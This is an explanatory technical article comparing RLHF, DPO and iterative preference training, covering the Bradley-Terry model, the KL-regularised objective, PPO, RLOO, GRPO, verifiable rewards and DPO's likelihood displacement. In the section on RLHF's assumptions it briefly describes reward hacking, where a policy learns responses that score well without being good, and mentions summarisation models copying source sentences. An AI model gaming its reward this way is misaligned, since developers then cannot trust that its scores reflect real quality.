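# RLHF, DPO and iterative preference training: what each assumes about reward models and online sampling

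## Comparison data and the goal all three methods share

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgements about which of two responses is better. This stage usually comes after pretraining, which teaches the model to continue text, and supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate good answers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI noted that the training objective for imitation doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym. Judgements of whole responses can reflect the difference between these errors.

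Developers mostly use one of three methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a separate network, the reward model, to predict the judgements, and then train the language model on its own new samples to produce responses that score well. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the language model directly on a fixed set of judged pairs, without a reward model. In iterative methods, they repeatedly sample responses from the current model, collect judgements on them, and update the model with a DPO-style loss. RLHF is the oldest of the three, and in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits it with making ChatGPT's success possible.

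In reinforcement learning terms, the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy is a frozen model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning, and training penalises the policy for diverging from it.

### Why developers collect comparisons and not scores

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked by a labeller as chosen and the other as rejected. The labeller may be a person, another language model or an automatic checker. "Chosen" means only that the response was better than the other one. Lambert notes that both responses may be wrong, and that a model can still learn from the choice between them. The mark also doesn't record how much better the chosen response was. In its early work, Anthropic collected ratings on an eight-point scale,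 from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, but reduced them to binary choices before training.

People are bad at giving scores out of ten, even though such scores would seem to carry more information than comparisons. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, reported that labellers struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, while in synthetic tests comparisons were almost as useful as true scores. Scores also cluster: when Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate a small model's responses from 1 to 7, about 80% of the responses landed above the midpoint, many with a perfect 7. If two responses both get a 7, a learning algorithm can't tell which is better, whereas a forced choice between them gives it a preference to learn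 from. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which introduced a dataset with both kinds of label, cites survey research by McCarty and Shrum from 2000 in which forced ranking separated the options better than ratings did.

Comparisons and ratings, though, can measure different things. Bansal and colleagues collected both independently on the same responses and checked whether the higher-rated response was also the preferred one. The two disagreed in 58% of cases for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Ties inflate those figures, because choosing either of two equally rated responses counts as a disagreement, and most conflicts were on pairs that labellers saw as close. But some of the disagreement looks real. In one case, people rated the denser response higher but preferred the more accurate one when comparing them side by side. By contrast, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that when language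 models are the judges, side-by-side comparison can exaggerate trivial differences of tone or style that a judge scoring one response at a time would ignore.

The labels are noisy as well. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely for their summarisation work, but the labellers agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A training method therefore has to infer a graded measure of quality from noisy binary choices.

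### The Bradley-Terry model

Nearly everyone makes that step with a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden numerical quality, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a labeller preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

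The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. To fit the model, developers find the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. They can estimate the size of the gap between two rewards from how often labellers disagree. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so we can't tell from comparisons alone whether a response is good in absolute terms.

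This is a strong assumption. If B beats A 73% of the time and C beats B 73% of the time, then C must beat A 88% of the time, because the odds multiply. A dataset in which C beats A only 60% of the time doesn't fit the model, even though it contains no cycle. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the model holds exactly when each response can be assigned a positive number such that, for every pair in the data, the ratio of "A beat B" records to "B beat A" records equals A's number divided by B's. Drawing the chosen and rejected responses independently, for example from a good generator and a bad one, guarantees this.

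Cycles are the clearest violation. Suppose three labellers rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each labeller is consistent, but as a group they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. This is Condorcet's paradox, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that no reward model of any form can represent these group preferences. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts an even split on each pair instead of the observed 67%.

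Systematic disagreement does damage even without a cycle. Suppose 60% of labellers rank the responses A-B-C and the other 40% rank them B-C-A. A majority prefers A to either rival. But B beats C every time and A 40% of the time, an average of 70%, against 60% for A. If every pair appears equally often, the fitted reward ranks B first. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that, in general, Bradley-Terry fitting combines differing raters' preferences by Borda count, a voting method that ranks options by their average success against the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) extends this to the policy, where training moves probability towards responses with high Borda scores. Developers adopt this voting rule without choosing it, though it isn't obviously a bad one, since nobody in the example ranks B last.

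Pairwise comparisons alone don't reveal factions among labellers. If half the labellers rank A-B-C and half rank C-B-A, every pair splits evenly, as it would if they had all chosen at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of the theory, cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that a single rater's judgements may also shift with their state while they work. This is still a hypothesis, and it is hard to check on datasets that record only the prompt, the two responses and the choice.

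Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make a more basic objection, that agreement among labellers doesn't measure how much an improvement matters. Nearly every labeller will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake or one without dangerous medical advice, so Bradley-Terry assigns both improvements about the same gap in reward. They prove that no algorithm that uses only comparisons can always find the model a developer would like best, because comparisons don't show which prompts matter more. They propose asking labellers how much they would pay for the better response. Five labellers did so for over 25,000 pairs and took roughly 6–10% longer than with plain comparisons. On held-out pairs, a model trained on these amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. That is encouraging, though a model trained on the amounts should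 predict them better than one trained only on choices.

These faults should matter less in choosing between the three methods than one might expect, because RLHF's usual reward model, the standard DPO loss and iterative training with a DPO-style loss all assume Bradley-Terry. They do bear on the choice in one way: when the assumption fails, the fitted reward depends on which responses someone chose to compare, as well as on what people prefer. Pukdee and colleagues show that fitting then finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data.

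### The shared goal and its exact solution

With a reward in hand, the obvious aim is a policy whose responses earn as much of it as possible on average. Taken alone, that aim produces rubbish. Ziegler and colleagues, training a model to continue stories with positive sentiment, needed a constraint to keep the text coherent. The constraint that became standard is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

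$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here π is the policy, π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference policy, and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π<sub>ref</sub>. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable.

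This objective has an exact solution, which is unusual in machine learning and which much of the theory leans on. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, state it as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

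The optimal policy π* gives each response a probability equal to its reference probability times the exponential of its reward over β, divided by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*) for each prompt. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximizer.

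Three possible responses are enough to see it work.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Reference × exp(reward), for β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.48 |
| **Optimal probability, β = 1** | **0.18** | **0.29** | **0.53** |
| Reference × exp(2 × reward), for β = 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.22 | 10.92 |
| **Optimal probability, β = 0.5** | **0.04** | **0.16** | **0.80** |

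At β = 1, the average reward rises from 0.70 under the reference policy to 1.35, with a KL penalty of 0.32, for a net value of 1.03. A policy that always answered C would get a reward of 2 but a KL penalty of 1.61, for a net value of 0.39, which is lower than the reference policy's 0.70. Halving β weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference policy and raises C's share to 80%.

Adding 10 to all three rewards would leave every probability in the table unchanged. Comparisons cannot reveal such a constant, and the optimal policy doesn't depend on it. The size of the gaps between rewards does affect the policy, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Noisier labels produce smaller fitted gaps, so the policy moves less for the same β. Consensus among labellers therefore determines how far training moves the policy, the substitution Whitfill and Slocum criticize.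 A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, whatever its reward.

Nobody can compute this solution directly for a real language model, because Z sums over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues used continuations of only 24 tokens (words or fragments of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows more than 10<sup>112</sup> different continuations. RLHF approaches the optimum by sampling responses and reinforcing those that score well, while DPO rearranges the formula so that Z cancels.

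### Two things that "online" can mean

Arguments about these methods often concern whether training is "online", a word that covers two separate things. The first is fresh responses, meaning that the current policy generates the training text. The second is fresh judgements, meaning that the true source of the preferences, usually people, judges those responses during training.

In ordinary RLHF, the policy generates new responses throughout training, but their scores usually come from a reward model that developers fitted beforehand on responses from earlier policies. The term "offline" can be misleading in older papers. When Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they had moved to an "offline" setting, they meant that they sent comparisons to labellers in large batches. Their policy still learned from its own new samples, which many later writers would call online. "On-policy" also has more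 than one meaning. In reinforcement learning, it means data from the most recent version of the policy, but Lambert observes that people who collect preference data often mean only that the responses came from the same family of models.

In an early experiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained some policies against a reward model fitted once, on samples from the original model. For others, they kept collecting human labels on the current policy's output and retrained the reward model 19 more times. Both groups of policies learned from fresh responses, so the comparison isolates the effect of fresh judgements. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy with continuing labels 71% of the time. On two simpler tasks, positive sentiment and vivid description, preferences split 50–50 and 52–48. Fresh judgements can therefore matter a good deal on a harder task, but the summarisation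 result calls for some caution. The models had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy.

Iterative methods get fresh judgements only if people, or whoever else the developers ultimately want to satisfy, label each new round. If a reward model trained before the first round labels the responses instead, the responses are new but the information about preferences is no newer than in ordinary RLHF. The table shows the usual form of each method.

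| Method | Is there a separate reward model? | Whose responses does the policy train on? | How old are they? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes, normally fitted before policy training begins | Its own | New in each batch |
| DPO | No | Those in a fixed dataset, from the reference policy or from other models | All older than the training run |
| Iterative methods | Optional, as the labeller | Its own, from the start of the round | Up to one round |

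## RLHF: learn a reward model, then train on fresh samples

RLHF approaches the optimal policy by trial and error. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and video games. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people compare short stretches of an agent's behaviour, trained a network to predict their choices, and trained the agent to maximise the network's predictions. Lambert treats this work as the primary reference, though an earlier system, TAMER, had already learned a reward model from people's scores of an agent's actions. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues used it for summaries in 2020.

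In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended RLHF to a wide range of instructions. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on labellers' written answers to about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI later said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, with slight differences in data collection.

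### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. The original layer turns the network's internal representation of a text into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace it with a layer that outputs a single number, normally computed at the end of the response. They then train the network on preference pairs with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

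where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. This is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded choice. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores higher by 2, and rises to 2.13 if it scores lower by 2. The correction to the score gap is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 50%, 12% and 88% in these cases. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly therefore hardly change it, while confident mistakes change it a lot. Unfortunately, some of those "mistakes" are mislabelled pairs.

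To save labelling time, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When they shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response appeared in several pairs. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same update fixed the problem. It also took less compute, because the network processed each response only once.

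They used a reward model of 6 billion parameters, even for the policy of 175 billion, because it saved computing power and training a full-size reward model could be unstable. The reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied their training data 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70%. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward models had little room to improve on responses of this kind.

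### From scores to updates

With the reward model frozen, training the policy becomes a loop. The policy samples a response to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores it. The training code then subtracts a penalty for drift:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The subtracted term, averaged over the policy's own samples, equals β times the KL divergence in the shared objective. For a single response, it can be positive or negative. With β at 0.1, a response that has become 20 times as likely as it was under the reference policy loses 0.3 points, while one that has become less likely gains points.

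The next step is less obvious, because nobody can differentiate through the random choice of words. REINFORCE, an estimator that Williams published in 1992, avoids the problem by changing the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x).$$

The gradient on the right is the direction that makes the sampled response more likely. The baseline b estimates the reward of a typical response. Responses with rewards above b become more likely and those with rewards below b become less likely, in proportion to the difference.

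Suppose every reward lies between 9 and 11. Without a baseline, each update raises the probability of whatever response the policy sampled, and good responses gain on bad ones only because their increases are slightly larger. It would take many samples for that difference to outweigh the effect of which responses were sampled by chance. Subtracting a baseline of 10 makes the rewards run from −1 to 1, so updates immediately lower the probability of bad responses. The average direction of the update doesn't change, because probabilities must add up to 1 and an equal push on all of them cancels out. Subtracting the baseline also removes the arbitrary constant in the rewards that comparisons can't determine. The main variants of RLHF differ mostly in how they get the baseline.

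### PPO: a learned baseline and a limit on each update

InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed for simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). PPO gets its baseline from another network, the value model, which reads the prompt and the response so far and predicts the reward still to come. A token's advantage estimates how much more reward followed it than the value model had predicted. The reward model scores only the finished response, so PPO uses the value model's predictions to assign credit to individual tokens. If the predicted reward jumps halfway through an answer, the tokens at the jump get more of the credit. A setting called λ controls how far the advantage estimate relies on these predictions. At λ = 1, the estimate uses the whole reward that the response went on to earn.

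PPO also limits how far the policy can move on one batch. Sampling is slow, so developers like to take several gradient steps on the same responses, but after the first step the policy is no longer the one that generated them. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of token t under the current policy divided by its probability when sampled, and let $A_t$ be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

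where clip holds the ratio between the two limits and ε is typically 0.2. Take a token with a positive advantage and an initial probability of 0.10. Once its probability reaches 0.12, raising it further earns nothing. With a negative advantage, the incentive to lower it stops at 0.08. The minimum is there for changes in the wrong direction. If updates for other tokens have dragged a good token down to 0.05, the clipped term doesn't apply and the full correction remains.

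Schulman and colleagues tested each variant on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit. The second average is negative because training went badly wrong on one task.

### Replacing the value model with averages

PPO's safeguards make sense for a network that starts out random, where one bad update can ruin the rest of training. A fine-tuned language model starts with nearly all its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that most of PPO is therefore unnecessary in RLHF. In their runs, clipping affected less than 5% of each batch on average, and removing it did no harm. The reward was highest at λ = 1, the setting that relies least on the value model.

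"Back to Basics" replaces PPO with the older REINFORCE algorithm, treating the whole response as one action. For a baseline, it tries a running average of past rewards, and then REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. GPT-4 preferred summaries from RLOO with four samples to the dataset's reference summaries 78% of the time, compared with 68% for PPO. On dialogue with the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 64% and 32%. The dialogue gap is weak evidence for RLOO because the PPO model's replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, against about 61 for RLOO, so the PPO run had probably gone wrong. That supports the complaint that PPO is hard to tune, but doesn't show how well it does when properly tuned.

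*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which uses a similar idea but keeps PPO's clipped ratio. The paper argues that a value model is typically about as large as the policy, and is hard to make accurate at every token when the score arrives only at the end. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. For example, if four responses to one prompt score 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2, the baseline is 0.5.

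| Score | GRPO advantage, without normalisation | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.13 |
| −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.93 |

Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. The update makes the 1.2 response much more likely and the −0.2 response much less likely, and barely changes the probability of the other two. The 0.4 response becomes slightly less likely despite its positive score, because the policy's average score is higher. RLOO's advantages are the same numbers multiplied by 4/3, since each response is left out of its own baseline.

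The full version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is 0.5 here, so the advantages double. If the four scores were ten times closer together, the standard deviation would also be ten times smaller, and the advantages would be the same. A near tie therefore changes the policy as much as a clear win. The division discards the size of the gaps between scores, which the reward model had estimated from how often labellers disagreed.

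GRPO puts the KL penalty directly in the loss instead of subtracting it from each reward. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and made one update per batch. The policy being updated was therefore the one that generated the responses, so the probability ratio was 1, clipping had no effect, and GRPO was much closer to REINFORCE than its formula suggests.

GRPO does not use a value model, but it still needs a reward model unless something else supplies the scores. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as not requiring an estimated reward model, although the paper's outline of the algorithm takes a reward model as an input.

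### What RLHF assumes

The reward model must be able to represent people's preferences. A single score can't do this when a group's preferences run in a cycle, so the policy gets a flat signal even where people have clear majority views. Zeng and colleagues describe an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which fits a model that takes two responses and predicts which one people would prefer. It then looks for a policy that no rival policy beats on average. One version won 59.8% of comparisons against an RLHF-trained model on summarisation, but the two-sided optimisation is harder. A reward model can also fail in a more ordinary way, by missing something that matters, such as an error that labellers couldn't spot. More sampling doesn't fix this, because it only trains the policy more efficiently towards the wrong target.

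The reward model must also stay accurate on outputs unlike its training data. This assumption is probably the most fragile, because the more training changes the policy, the less its responses resemble the ones labellers judged. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT involved outputs from the supervised models, and only some involved outputs from policies already trained by reinforcement learning. If some responses score well without being good, training makes them more common, a failure known as reward hacking.

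The KL penalty limits this less than one might think. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out that a bounded divergence still allows some responses to become vastly more likely. Suppose training raises one response's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred and leaves the rest in proportion. The divergence is only 0.08, a quarter of what the optimal policy incurred in the three-response example at β = 1. If the reward model badly overrates that response, the penalty may not be enough to stop the increase. A more direct remedy is to collect new comparisons on the current best policy and retrain the reward model, which Ouyang and colleagues note developers can do repeatedly. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of this that trains the reward model on the policy's latest samples mixed with 10% older data. It also resets the reference policy to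 the current policy each time, so the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the starting point.

RLHF also needs enough compute for sampling, since every batch requires newly generated text and a score for each response. Developers with too little compute can sample fewer responses per prompt, which makes the baseline noisier, or reuse old batches, which makes training less on-policy. Sampling fewer responses may reduce performance only slightly. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, RLOO's average win rate was 61.3% with two samples per prompt and 61.9% with four, though these were small models writing short responses.

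Finally, RLHF needs someone who can tune the optimiser. If β is too high, the policy hardly changes, and if it is too low, the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors. PPO also requires choosing a clipping limit and λ, and training a second network. Even when labellers prefer the trained model's answers, it can get worse at other tasks. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, though Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text. Lambert, who favours reinforcement learning, concedes that it takes a far larger investment in infrastructure than DPO-like methods.

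### The case for RLHF

Advocates of RLHF point out that human judgements are expensive to collect. A preference pair covers only two responses to one prompt, but a reward model trained on many pairs can score any response to any prompt, as often as developers like. In InstructGPT's last stage, the policy learned from the reward model's scores on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

The policy also learns from text it produces itself. If it starts to pad its answers with apologies, the reward model can give those samples lower scores, and the next update then makes the padding rarer. A dataset collected before the habit appeared may contain no example of it. Zeng and colleagues argue that combining an explicit reward model with fresh samples reduces this mismatch between a policy's outputs and its preference data. They conclude that reinforcement learning appears necessary to get the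 most out of a model.

Song and colleagues also argue that estimating drift takes samples from the policy, because the KL divergence in the shared objective is an average over the policy's own responses. The earlier response, whose probability rose from one in a million to one in a hundred, appears about once in every hundred of the policy's samples and loses 9.2β points each time. In a dataset drawn from the reference policy, it would appear about once in a million responses, so training on that dataset would almost certainly never penalise it.

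The argument about drift is hard to dispute because it is simple arithmetic. The argument about reusing the reward model is weaker, because it depends on how accurate the model is on new responses, and researchers disagree about whether a separate reward model generalises better than a policy trained directly on the pairs. Lambert makes a more practical argument, that updates from reinforcement learning "generally help the model a lot", though he admits that this is hard to quantify.

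### When a checker replaces the reward model

For some tasks, a program can test whether a response is right, for example by comparing a maths answer with a known solution or running code against test cases. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such a checker in place of the learned reward model, and otherwise runs the same loop of sampling, scoring and updating. In one reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a response earned 1 point for the correct format and lost 1 for an incorrect one. It earned 2 more for an answer that fully matched the solution, and lost 1.5 for a partial mismatch or 2 for a missing or unreadable answer.

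Using a checker removes the need for preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model. It also largely removes one of the two reasons for a KL penalty, which is to keep responses where the reward model is reliable, because the checker applies the same test however far the policy drifts. Some methods combine the two approaches. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, used a learned reward model whose training labels came from checking whether answers were correct.

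Sampling matters even more than before, because the policy learns only from groups that contain both correct and incorrect responses. If a correct response scores 1 and an incorrect one 0, a group with one success in four gives that response an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero. For a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time, a group of 4 has about a 4% chance of containing a success, while a group of 64 has a 47% chance. Developers therefore need large groups, or problems that the policy already solves sometimes.

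A checker's other limit is its scope. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data, and no program can mark the responses right or wrong. Lambert therefore treats verifiable rewards as a separate stage of training alongside preference learning. This stage can be narrow without doing harm elsewhere. Reinforcement learning for Tülu 3, an openly documented model from the research institute Ai2, used only maths prompts, and the model kept its abilities on a broad range of other tasks. But training can change a policy in any respect that the checker doesn't measure. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained purely on rule-based rewards, learned to reason well but mixed languages in its answers. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added supervised fine-tuning and preference-based training in the later stages to repair the model's language.

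## DPO: train the model directly on a fixed set of comparisons

Unlike RLHF, DPO doesn't need a reward model or checker to score responses during training, or a steady supply of new responses to score. The two methods share an objective whose exact solution gives the optimal policy for any reward function. Rafailov and colleagues observed that we can also use this solution in reverse, to work out which reward a given policy would be optimal for. Developers can therefore fit the Bradley-Terry model to preference pairs by adjusting the policy itself, with ordinary supervised training.

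### Deriving the loss

Taking logarithms of the formula for the optimal policy and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term is easy to compute, because it needs only the response's probability under two models. The second contains Z(x), a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

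$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

In the earlier example, three responses had rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and at β = 1 the optimal policy moved their probabilities from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probabilities are about −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is below the true reward by log Z, which is about 1.03, so the differences between them equal the differences between the true rewards. Those differences are all that can be learned about the rewards from comparisons.

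Nobody knows π* in advance, so DPO puts the policy in training, π, in its place and minimises the negative log-probability of the recorded choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right),$$

averaged over the dataset. This is the loss for fitting a reward model in RLHF, with β times a log-ratio where the reward model's score used to be. Each training step needs four numbers: the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy and under the reference policy. The two reference numbers never change, so developers can compute them once before training, which according to Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the same textbook, halves peak memory use.

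### What each update does

Write $\hat r(x,y)$ for β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>), the implicit reward. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\;\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_c\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r\mid x)\big].$$

Each training step moves against the gradient, so the bracketed term raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The σ factor is the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong choice, so the pairs it gets most confidently wrong receive the most weight, as in fitting a reward model. This weight starts at 0.5 because the policy starts out identical to the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues found that without it, the model's text could degenerate. The β at the front scales the step, while the β inside the implicit reward sets how far the probabilities must move before a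 pair counts as learned.

If β = 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one, the chosen response is 7.4 times as likely as under the reference policy, and the rejected one is 0.37 times as likely. Their implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, a margin of 0.3. The loss is 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start, and the weight on the next update is 0.43.

To bring the loss down to 0.13, the margin must reach 2, so the log-ratios must differ by 20. The odds of the chosen response against the rejected one then have to grow by a factor of 485 million. If each response has 100 tokens, changing the probability of each token by about 10% is enough.

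DPO removes the separate reward network and the search for responses that score well, but it still learns an implicit reward, so the common description of it as having "no reward model" is half true. After training, the implicit reward can score any response against others to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can express every Bradley-Terry reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The drawback is that the same parameters determine both the reward and the model's responses, so an update that improves the ranking of a pair also changes what the model generates, not always for the better.

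### Likelihood displacement

Log-ratios of −5 and −8 also give a margin of 0.3 and the same loss of 0.55, but here the chosen response is about 150 times less likely than under the reference policy, and the rejected one about 3,000 times less likely. Because the loss depends only on the difference, it can be the same for a policy that has learned to give the chosen response and one that has almost stopped giving either. The lost probability has gone to other responses, which the labeller never saw.

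Lowering the rejected response's probability is often an easier way to reduce the loss than raising the chosen response's. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes this to the logarithm, which magnifies changes in small probabilities. Cutting the rejected response's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 widens the margin as much as raising the chosen response's from 0.1 to 1.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". Earlier papers had attributed it to limited model capacity, long responses, large numbers of training pairs or the initial fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues tested a case too simple for most of these explanations to apply. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answer was a single token. They fine-tuned the model to give the preferred answer, then ran DPO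 on one prompt. The table shows the chosen answer's probability before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Training pair | Probability of the chosen answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also Maybe, No and Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "No", but also Yes |
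| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

The first row is harmless because "yes" in another form means the same thing. In the other rows, training the model to prefer one answer over a similar one made the opposite answer more likely.

This happens because of how a language model chooses a token. The network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. Each token has its own list, and the more closely that list aligns with the hidden state, the higher the token's score and probability. Training on a pair moves the hidden state towards the chosen token and away from the rejected one. If the two tokens are similar, most of that movement cancels, leaving only the difference between them. Suppose a model placed Yes, No and Never on a scale of agreement at 1, −1 and −2. Preferring No to Never moves the hidden state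 by (−1) − (−2) = +1, towards agreement. The score for Never falls by 2, the score for No falls by 1, and the score for Yes rises by 1. No now ranks above Never, but the model is also more likely to answer Yes.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity, the CHES score, from the model's hidden states along each response. They sorted pairs of responses from a public dataset, UltraFeedback, by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. Training lowered the probability of the chosen responses more when the two responses in each pair were more similar, and raised it when they were least similar. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the effect.

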